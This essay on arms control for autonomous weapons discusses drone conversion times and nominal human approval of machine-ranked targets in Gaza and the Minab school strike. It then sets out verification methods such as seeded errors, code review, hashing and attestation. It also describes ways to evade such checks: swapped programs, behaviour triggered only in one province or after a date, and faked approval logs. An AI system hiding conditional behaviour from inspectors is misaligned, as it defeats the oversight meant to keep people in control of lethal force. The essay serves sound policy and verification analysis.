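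### When a rule or a setting keeps the person involved

Some weapons could attack without a person, but their owners have chosen to keep one involved. The clearest American case is Anduril's Altius drones, which reportedly wait for an operator's approval. Just Security describes them as able to coordinate in hunting groups through a software platform called Lattice. Anduril advertises teams of such systems "under the command of a single human operator". The drones may wait for approval because of their design, their operating procedure or both.

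If a software setting makes the drone wait for the operator, someone has to change that setting to remove the wait, and an inspector with access to the software might find the change. If the drone waits only because a manual tells the operator to look carefully before pressing a button, the army can drop the careful look without touching the drone.

Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by the American company AeroVironment, could pursue a selected target after the link failed, but people largely piloted them and gave up control only at the final dive. Pursuing a target that somebody has chosen is much easier than finding one. Unless those versions could also search for targets, AeroVironment would have had to add software to make them autonomous weapons, because a change of orders would not have been enough.

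A Ukrainian drone company has tested a mode that removes the human operator altogether. Its owner, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist that ten of its quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in "Terminator Mode" in a 2024 test, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The drones sent back no video, and nobody could call them off. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck.

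Kokhanovskyy, the only witness to have spoken publicly, sells drones and may have reason to overstate their performance. But the result he describes is modest, since ten drones seem to have hit about three things. He says his company has not repeated the test. Ukraine's defence ministry currently forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only for the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

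Navies and air-defence units have lived with such settings for decades. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that most weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were defensive. Their examples include the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system. As in the American exemption for such weapons, their automatic fire is meant for attacks that leave a person no time to respond. (A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds.)

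A Patriot crew can approve each launch or switch the system to automatic, and the radar, launcher and missiles are the same in both modes. An enemy who watched the battery all day would see no difference before it fired, and might not see one when it did.

Not every weapon can be made autonomous by flipping a switch. The Patriot can be switched to automatic mode in seconds because engineers spent years building and testing that mode for the fairly narrow job of shooting down aircraft and missiles. The Phalanx has an even narrower job. Neither system could use its automatic mode to look for a fuel truck on a busy road.

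### How fast software changes, and who can see it

Aircraft software used to be tied to one type of aircraft. The US Air Force now has a standard architecture that separates autonomous mission software from the airframe, so the same aircraft can run programs from different companies. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) reports that the Air Force validated the architecture on several uncrewed aircraft in February 2026. Two months later, Northrop Grumman's test aircraft Talon IQ made a three-hour flight during which control moved between autonomy programs from three companies while the aircraft kept manoeuvring. Somebody watching from the ground would not have seen control change.

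Owners can also update many machines at once from a distance. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones and AI to recognise approaching drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model. The team then updates every station remotely.

These examples only partly support the claim about speed. Talon IQ switched between finished programs that its engineers had already adapted to a common architecture. Zvook's team added one more sound to a system that already recognised many. The examples suggest that an owner can install finished software very fast, but they don't show that developers can write it and make it work as quickly.

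A satellite can't photograph a software update, but programmers, test crews and operators know about it, and computers may keep records of it. Cheap drones may also be slower to convert than expensive ones. A small drone without an antenna can't receive an update by radio, so somebody has to load the software by hand, and doing that for a hundred thousand drones takes a lot of people.

### What a setting cannot supply

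An unarmed reconnaissance drone must be fitted with a weapon before it can attack. This is a slight obstacle for small FPV drones, because units routinely change their payloads. A large reconnaissance aircraft not designed to carry missiles needs mounts to hold them, wiring to fire them and tests to show that they separate safely. This work takes time, and some of it is visible from outside.

A reconnaissance drone can find a target for another weapon to hit. In Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, describes how a drone sends what it detects to software, which places it on a live map and notifies the nearest artillery unit. Ukraine has a system of this kind called Delta, and Russia has been issuing its own, Svod, to front-line units since trials in late 2025. Both countries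 say that a commander still chooses among the options the software presents. An army could remove the commander from this process, making the drone part of an autonomous weapon without modifying the drone itself.

Data is a more serious obstacle. In 2022 Ukrainian volunteers trained software to spot Russian vehicles in footage from fixed cameras along main roads. Then the Russians withdrew from the north, vehicles stopped moving freely along roads, and the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which objects appear at different sizes and from different angles, and people had to label large amounts of it by hand. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. Ukraine also shares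 battlefield data with allied countries through a project called Brave1 Dataroom, so a state that can't collect such data itself may be able to get it from an ally.

A rough ability to recognise vehicles is comparatively easy to develop. ZIR trained its software on openly available data, and it can tell tanks, trucks, artillery and infantry from civilian cars and minivans. But correctly labelling a vehicle as a minivan does not indicate who is inside.

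Testing takes longer still. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that automatic target recognition got rapidly worse in bad weather and cluttered surroundings. It has improved a good deal since, but CSIS still listed fog, snow, decoys and dense towns as problems in 2025. As the Lieber Institute points out, software that learns needs far more testing than the software in older weapons, which didn't change once in service. It is especially hard to test under jamming.

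Operators can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, because the software does the difficult flying, but commanders have more to learn. Kokhanovskyy said of his drones that "everything it sees will be killed", so whoever launches them must be certain that no friendly patrol is in the area. An army needs rules for closing off an area, deciding when to launch the drones, and assigning responsibility if they kill the wrong people. It also needs soldiers who trust the machines, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that many did not.

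All of this is a good argument that a reliable autonomous weapon takes years. It is a weaker argument that a state can't break its promise quickly, because a weapon doesn't have to be reliable to be autonomous. The drone in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall on its way to the petrol station. It was a poor weapon, and a ban on autonomous weapons would still have covered it. (The evidence on other suspected cases, such as Russia's V2U and Turkey's Kargu-2, is more disputed.)

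An army that insists on low error rates has to test its drones for much longer before letting them attack autonomously than one that tolerates misses and dead civilians. Under a reciprocal limit, the more careful side would therefore be slower to respond to a breach.

### Which conversions are quick

The time needed depends mainly on what is missing.

| Starting point | What has to change | Rough time |
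| --- | --- | --- |
| Air-defence system with an automatic mode | A setting | Seconds |
| Attack drone that finds targets but waits for approval | A setting or an order | Minutes to days |
| Piloted attack drone | A recognition and guidance kit, adapted to the model | Several weeks to a month |
| Small unarmed drone with recognition software | A payload and attack software | Weeks |
| Large unarmed reconnaissance aircraft | Weapon mountings, release tests and attack software | Months to years |
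| Any of these, against a new kind of target | New data and retraining | A week to several months |
| A force that can depend on such weapons | Testing, training and doctrine | Years |

The time for fitting a kit is ZIR's own figure for a drone model its engineers haven't worked with before. Further drones of the same model should take less time. The kit alone doesn't make a drone fully autonomous, because ZIR is still developing the ability to search an area without a pilot. The one-week figure comes from Zvook, which has the advantage of working with sounds. The other times are estimates, and a country at war would probably be faster than some of them.

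Only the slow conversions would give a rival some warning, and a state can do most of the slow work without breaking a limit on autonomous attacks. It can use reconnaissance drones to collect footage and test recognition software, and it can train its crews with weapons whose targets a person selects. The step to autonomous attack is then much shorter, which is why breakout is a worry with this kind of limit. Ukraine, which aims to keep a person in every decision to attack, has probably done much of this work already.

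## When a person approves what the machine has chosen

A rule like Ukraine's, which requires a person in every decision to attack, does not specify how much that person must decide. The person may study the target for an hour, or only press a button after software has done everything else. Most governments' definitions would count both as human selection. A state could therefore keep its promise while the decision-support software that ranks its targets in effect determined whom it attacked.

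### From surveillance to a ranked list

Suppose an army wants to find the fighters among the 100,000 adults of a town. It has phone records, drone footage, intercepted messages and old intelligence files. Software first combines the records that seem to belong to the same person, such as a phone number, a face and an address, into one entry. If a man has given his old phone to his brother, the entry may already be wrong. Analysts then give the software examples of people they believe are fighters, and it learns which patterns distinguish them from everyone else. It scores each adult on how closely they fit those patterns. Someone chooses a threshold, and everyone who scores above it goes on a list, ranked from highest to lowest. An officer opens the first entry, sees a name, a photograph, an address and a score, and approves or rejects the target.

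The threshold matters a lot because fighters are rare. Suppose there are 2,000 in the town. With the threshold at 90 out of 100, the list might contain 1,000 fighters and 100 other people. Lowering it to 70 might add 600 fighters and 1,500 others, so that half of the 3,200 people on the list aren't fighters. The software would still have wrongly marked fewer than 2 percent of the town's civilians, which seems low, and the officer would see the same kind of entry as before. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from RUSI, a defence institute in London, points out that the choice of threshold affects whom an army attacks.

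The officer's screen also leaves things out. It may not show how old the photograph is, who else lives at the address, or which evidence points the other way. She may be free to reject a target for any reason, but without this information she may not know she has one. By the time she sees the entry and decides on that one target, other people have already chosen the examples, the threshold and the screen layout used for thousands of targets.

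### What an informed judgement needs

An officer who approves a target the machine has chosen is exercising judgement if she would probably have refused a bad one. If she would have approved it whatever the evidence, her approval is nominal. Watching her approve a good target doesn't show which is the case, because that depends on what she would have done with a bad one.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, takes from the philosopher Peter Asaro the view that a legitimate decision to kill requires a person with time to deliberate, suitable training, good information and responsibility for the result. For someone who reviews a machine's proposals, this comes down to roughly four needs:

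- She needs enough time to examine the evidence and think about what could be wrong with it.
- She needs information that did not pass through the same software, such as a fresh photograph or a call to an analyst who knows the area.
- She needs the authority to refuse, without a quota to meet or a superior who treats each refusal as an obstacle.
- She needs to understand how the system goes wrong, including how often and with what kinds of target.

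Even a conscientious army may struggle to provide the last of these. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists technical complexity, military secrecy, commercial secrecy, missing documents and a lack of training among the things that can hide a system's workings from its users. An officer may then be applying the law to an account of the situation that she cannot check.

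To deal with the shortage of time, Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would work through likely situations in simulation, slowed down where necessary, and write down beforehand what an autonomous system may do in each. This could suit a ship's defensive gun, whose targets are fairly predictable, but it helps less when the facts change between the commanders' decision and the attack.

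### Israel's tools in Gaza

The best-known allegations of nominal approval concern the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, described a system of that name based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. Lavender marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its training data included civil defence workers. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men so that the air force could bomb them after they went home to their families.

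In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers knew that about one marking in ten was wrong, but said the army let them adopt these lists without thoroughly checking why the software had marked a person or examining the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm it was a man, and said people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

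If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 markings were errors. A marking did not necessarily lead to an attack, so this isn't a count of deaths. The 20-second check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man. At that speed, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours, about a year's work for ten people.

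The IDF rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", and that its analysts must examine each target independently. Its reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed fighters it may attack. In the same reply, the IDF accused Hamas of placing its fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools, and said its own strikes followed the rules on proportionality and precaution.

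The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, because the IDF describes what its rules require and what the database is for, while the officers describe how they used it. An army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it. Outsiders can't settle the matter because, as RUSI points out, judging the claims would require full access to the IDF's systems.

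Some further evidence supports the critics. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In a Guardian documentary from September 2026, *NAZA*, members of the Israeli military said they had used a secret system to bomb Palestinians at night along with their families, according to Anadolu Agency's *İsrail'in Gazze'de sivilleri toplu halde bombalayan gizli bir sistem kullandığı belirtildi*. The film adds witnesses, but it is not independent of the Lavender investigation because Yuval Abraham, who wrote that investigation, co-directed it.

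It is harder to say how much of the scale of the bombing came from software. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI supplied the means. He recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where Herzi Halevi, then head of the armed forces, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army had not approved that many. After 35 days the army had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel objects that each strike could look lawful by itself while nobody examined the total.

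But people also changed the policy. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment observed, in a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, that the IDF seemed to have relaxed its limit on civilian casualties. Abraham's sources described attacks on low-ranking fighters in their family homes. Software may have supplied the names, but commanders decided that killing a junior fighter justified bombing a house.

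### Maven and the school in Minab

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, a program made by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, officers can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Officials told Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, that the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, and that the total was 13,000 after a month.

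Reports differ on what the software did. The Decoder reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not create targets directly but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children.

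American databases listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. But by 2017 the school seems to have had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The strike's planners never saw those notes. They entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

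The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so explanations come mostly from unnamed officials. In March they told The New York Times that ordinary human error was a likely cause and new technology an unlikely one. Semafor's sources also blamed people. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said officials had ignored these warnings for "expediency", although the software for developing targets contained alerts.

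By September, officials involved in the Pentagon review were telling Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven. In Torpey's summary of their account, the other two failures were bad intelligence and outdated satellite images. It isn't clear why some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software failed. People familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some anomalies.

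Palantir's defence is fair but incomplete. Nobody has shown that Maven misread a picture, and the wrong label was years older than the war. But a reviewer who expects a program to catch stale records is less likely to look for them herself, and she can rely on it too much even when it works as its makers intended. The July and September accounts are also hard to reconcile. If the alerts that CNN's sources described were in Maven, its users had good reason to expect them, so perhaps the alerts were in another program.

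On either account, the reviewers lacked much of what they needed to make an informed judgement. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

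A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. President Trump blamed Iran in March and later said nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site.

In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked what part Maven had played in the Iran school strike, and they have had no public answer. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July. If a government still withholds such a file from the public nine months after its own legislators asked about it, a rival can hardly expect to receive it.

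### What the tempo proves

Armies review targets in parallel, so the time available for each depends on how many teams are working. A rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers gave them no thought.

| Teams working round the clock | Time per target at 1,000 in a day | Time per target at 13,000 in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3 minutes 19 seconds |
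| 20 | 29 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 5 hours 32 minutes |

Even these figures are based on the assumption that the review took place during the strikes. Staff can study a fixed site, such as a base, months before a war. The Minab compound had been in the databases for years, but nobody used that time to look at it again. The pace of a campaign therefore doesn't prove whether approval was informed or nominal.

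Tempo is better evidence when an observer also knows how many people reviewed the proposals and when they received them. Central Command's one remaining specialist in civilian harm would have needed 500 hours, or fifty ten-hour days, to spend half an hour on each of the first 1,000 targets. The earlier team of ten could have done it in five days. Similarly, if an army finds a mobile missile launcher in the morning and destroys it at noon, reviewers had at most a few hours to study that target.

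A rival could roughly estimate the maximum review time for targets like the launcher from the number of strikes and reviewers. It can count many of the strikes by satellite, but it would have to learn the number of reviewers from spies or the other side. Time pressure is also partly a choice, and Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't plead lack of time if its own choice of method shortened the time for checking.

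### How people treat a machine's advice

People may follow bad advice from a machine even when they have the time and information to reject it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) by having students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. These students noticed 59 percent of the events the aid failed to point out, while students without an aid noticed 97 percent of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

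Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

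Training in AI may not remove automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had received such training. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored about 85 percent on a set of diagnostic cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73 percent.

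The study closest to military work is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft, in some cases with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to a targeting program might therefore make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors.

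None of these experiments measured officers approving real attacks. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and doctors face different pressures from soldiers. The size of the effect in a targeting cell is unknown. But the experiments give reason to doubt that having a trained person present is enough to catch the machine's mistakes.

### What an approval record can show

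An approval record shows that somebody used an officer's account to authorise a target at a certain time. It doesn't show whether that person assessed the target or merely clicked, even if the record is sealed against later changes. The five-minute rule for designating targets has the same weakness, since a 20-second glance would satisfy it. The parties could also ask for other evidence, starting with how often reviewers reject targets.

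If a program is wrong in 10 percent of its proposals and an officer rejects only one in 200, she lets through at least 95 percent of the errors. A very low rejection rate is therefore strong evidence of rubber-stamping, provided that the error rate is known and nobody has removed the bad proposals before she sees them. A high rate is less informative. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and she rejects 100 at random, her rejection rate matches the error rate, but about 90 errors remain. An army that knew its rival was counting rejections could order its officers to reject proposals at random, or add absurd targets for them to turn down.

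Someone also has to measure the error rate by finding out, after the strikes, who or what was really there. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked back at early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

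Viewing times are easier to collect. A log can record how long an entry stayed open and whether the officer looked at the underlying images or asked for a new one. A long run of 20-second approvals would suggest that she wasn't exercising judgement, unless another team had assessed the targets beforehand. But a long viewing time shows only that the entry was on the screen. If the software locked the approval button for ten minutes, an officer could open ten entries at once and spend a minute on each. An inspector could look for overlapping entries, or check whether she spent longer on difficult targets, but the army that writes the software could make it record plausible false times.

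Seeded errors, which are mistakes planted on purpose, come closest to testing what an officer would do with a bad target. Airport security services already use the method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice. An army could put false targets into the queue, with a block to prevent any launch, and count how many the officers refuse. One false target might be a site that the database lists as a base but that has a playground in recent photographs. An officer would pass if she asked for a recent photograph before approving it.

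The test needs many trials to show much. If reviewers catch 20 errors out of 20, their true success rate could still be as low as 86 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is above 99 percent, they would have to catch about 300 errors in a row.

An army could also choose errors that are easy to spot, warn its crews or put its best reviewers on duty. Letting the rival choose the errors would prevent some of this, but the rival would learn a good deal about how the army picks its targets. Reviewers who expect planted errors during a peacetime inspection may also check every proposal far more carefully than on the first day of a war.

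## What inspection before use can show

Planted errors and viewing times test the people who approve attacks. A more basic question for an inspector visiting a drone depot in peacetime is whether the weapons there need anyone's approval to attack, and the best-known view is that she can't find out.

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, concluded in its 2021 final report that states have no feasible technical way to show each other whether a particular weapon is autonomous. According to the report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, foreign inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would probably refuse because this would put the security of their weapons at risk. The commission called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

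In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) reaches nearly the same conclusion, although he wants a ban on autonomous weapons and the commission opposed one. He points out that the same drone can attack under a person's control or a computer's, depending only on its software. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software much too intrusive, and even if they allowed it, they could upload a modified version soon afterwards. He thinks it "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a weapon can't attack on its own. He limits this conclusion to checks before use, and proposes sealed records to show afterwards who controlled an attack.

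Altmann and NSCAI agree that verification is difficult, which helps because governments sometimes use verification as a pretext for rejecting treaties. Altmann recalls that verifiability was a major issue when the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999. The National Academies published reports on the technical questions in 2002 and 2012, and the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty. NSCAI also had other reasons to oppose a ban, including that it expected Russian and Chinese promises to be empty. Altmann has no such motive to exaggerate the difficulty.

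Permitted and forbidden weapons look alike, so inspectors have to examine the software to tell them apart. This is the only reason the software's secrecy and the owner's ability to replace it matter so much. Inspectors have to overcome both obstacles, because even a thorough reading of the code proves little if the owner can change it afterward.

### Bombers and missiles that looked alike

Arms controllers have dealt with look-alike weapons before. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. The Soviet Union used 31 aircraft of a Myasishchev bomber type as tankers and didn't want them counted as bombers. The United States didn't want to rely on the Soviet Union's word that they were tankers.

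The treaty's solution was "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can do a bomber's job. An aircraft with no bomb-bay doors, for example, can't drop bombs from a bay. The Soviet Union agreed to give the 31 tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Each side was to check the other's aircraft by national technical means (its own satellites, radars and signals intelligence), so no on-site inspections were needed. The treaty never entered into force, but both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

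The US Air Force also added a rounded fairing where the wing meets the fuselage on B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could count them. The fairing played no part in launching missiles, so an air force that wanted to cheat could have loaded them on a bomber without it. A missing bomb bay is better evidence than a missing fairing because it physically limits what the aircraft can do.

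The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 posed a harder problem. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which included the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, an intercontinental missile. The two had similar first stages, both travelled in closed canisters on mobile launchers, and the Soviet Union based SS-25s at some former SS-20 sites. An inspector looking at a closed SS-25 canister couldn't see whether it held an SS-20. The SS-25 was longer, however, so *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) overstates the similarity by describing the missiles as externally identical.

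Inspectors measured neutrons to check whether a canister held an SS-25 or an SS-20. The SS-20 normally carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall. Inspectors set up a detector beside the canister and compared its readings with the pattern expected from an SS-25. They didn't have to open the missile, and the method disrupted the base very little.

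This worked because the inspectors measured a property of the banned missile, and a crew couldn't turn three warheads into one by changing a setting. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, see no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what neural networks compute from their internal structure, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Inspectors therefore can't detect autonomy the way they detected neutrons, but they may still be able to check for cruder differences in the machines that carry the software.

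### Parts an inspector could look for

Weapon mounts are the easiest parts to check. For verification, Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors could then look for guns, bomb bays and hard points (the places under a wing or fuselage where weapons attach). European states have experience of this kind of work from inspecting bases and observing manoeuvres under the now-defunct Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and the Vienna Document, which is still valid. But Altmann counted around 40 countries with armed drones in 2024 and doesn't expect them to give the drones up.

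A large drone without mounts can't launch a missile until somebody rebuilds it. The absence of mounts is solid evidence about the drone, but not about a gun battery that fires automatically at the coordinates the drone sends. Checking for mounts also doesn't help with a loitering munition, which doesn't need one. The parties could still use the SALT II approach for part of their fleets, by keeping their armed drones but agreeing that certain large reconnaissance models will have no mounts. At least those models couldn't then become weapons through a software update.

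An AI chip would be a less reliable sign. A drone with no processor capable of analysing video can't recognise a truck by itself. But reconnaissance and terminal guidance need such chips too, so banning them would remove the functions that the reciprocal limit was supposed to allow. A drone without one could also still attack autonomously, as the Harpy has done against radars since the 1990s using conventional software. And small AI computers often come as modules that plug into a circuit board, so a technician could fit one after the inspector had gone.

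The lack of a command receiver is evidence against the owner. If a drone has no antenna or optical fibre, nobody can select a target for it after launch. That was true of the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. But somebody may have selected the target before launch, as with a cruise missile sent to the coordinates of a bridge, so a missing receiver doesn't prove that a weapon is autonomous. The inspector also has to know whether the weapon can search for targets.

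Finding a receiver proves even less, because it shows only that a person could send a command. The software may still be able to attack without waiting for one. Anduril's Altius has a link to its operator but, according to Just Security, is technically able to act without the operator's input. A treaty could require a receiver on every armed drone, and inspectors could check for one with little more than a screwdriver and a radio tester, but they would establish only that human control was possible.

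### Reading the code under guard

To find out whether a weapon waits for a command, inspectors have to look at how it controls the trigger. Suppose the rivals allow this for one model of attack drone. The review could go like this:

1. The owner declares which version of the program its drones carry.
2. Inspectors read the source code in a guarded room at the owner's site, on a computer without a network connection. They hand in their phones first and leave their notes behind.
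3. They watch engineers convert the source code into the program that runs on the drone, and compute its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes.
4. They pick drones at random from the depot, compute the hash of the program in each, and compare it with the one from the guarded room.

The last step matters because the owner could show inspectors one program and run a different one on the drones. If one drone in ten carries a different program, a random sample of 29 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred does, the inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

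An experienced programmer can check the ordinary code by tracing the command that fires the missile back through the program to see whether it requires a message from the operator. The recognition model is much harder to judge because it consists of millions of numbers set during training, and she can learn very little from reading them. She can test the model by feeding it recorded video, cutting the simulated radio link and watching for an attempt to attack. But if the program behaves differently inside one province, or after a certain date, she could run tests for weeks without meeting that condition.

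Owners also have good reason to keep the recognition model secret, because an enemy who had studied it could work out which paint, netting or decoys would fool it. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with warheads, whose owners can't let them see the design. Britain and Norway worked together on an "information barrier", a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only a red or green light. Altmann cites their project as one example states could follow when testing ways to check drones.

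A software version of that barrier would run agreed tests on the secret model and report only whether it passed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the tool this would need, a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed-off part of a processor. It could be set to run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. They are writing about large AI models in data centres, and they warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage. Even if a model passed the agreed tests, they might be the wrong tests.

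### A lock on the trigger

An owner could avoid much of this by separating the recognition model from the missile's release. A small separate circuit would control the release and respond only to a signed message from the operator's console. The main computer could still find, rank and follow trucks, but no wire would connect it to the release. Inspectors could then examine the circuit and the wiring without examining the secret model.

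Nuclear weapons have something similar in permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from arming a warhead. According to NSCAI, the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s because each side was safer if the other's warheads couldn't go off without permission. The commission wasn't sure whether AI has an equivalent.

A trigger lock would come fairly close to ensuring that a person approves each missile launch from a drone, but it has two weak points. First, a script at the console could send the signed message that releases the lock as soon as a target appeared, with no person in the room. Inspectors would have to examine the console as well, and an army can build another one. Second, if a loitering munition has no separate missile, the lock has to control the fuse, and a drone that dives at a person may kill him even if its warhead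 doesn't explode.

The lock would still slow down a breakout, because technicians would have to open and rewire every drone. For ten thousand drones, at half an hour each, that is 5,000 hours of work, or about a week for a hundred technicians. A week is not much warning, but without the lock the owner might make all the drones autonomous with one update, which would give no warning. The work of a hundred technicians is also harder to keep secret than that of one programmer.

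### How a drone could report its own software

The review in the guarded room doesn't solve the problem of replacement, since the owner can install a new program as soon as the inspectors leave. Attestation is meant to deal with that. It is a device's signed report of which software it is running, and an inspector can request it again and again:

1. A security chip in the drone contains a secret key that is supposed never to leave it.
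2. When the drone starts, the chip records the hash of each piece of software before that piece runs.
3. The inspector sends the drone a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the number together with the recorded hashes and sends back the result.
5. The inspector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program.

The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. If the owner has changed even a single character of the program, the hash won't match. An inspector could query every weapon in a depot each morning from abroad without seeing any of the code.

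Drones would be hard to query in wartime, when many would be out of contact and their radio signals could reveal their positions. An army at war also changes its software constantly. If it retrained a targeting model as often as Ukraine's Zvook team retrains its sound detector, inspectors might have to approve a new version every week, and an army under attack wouldn't wait for them. It might agree to freeze the code that controls the trigger while still updating the recognition model, which is another reason to keep the two separate.

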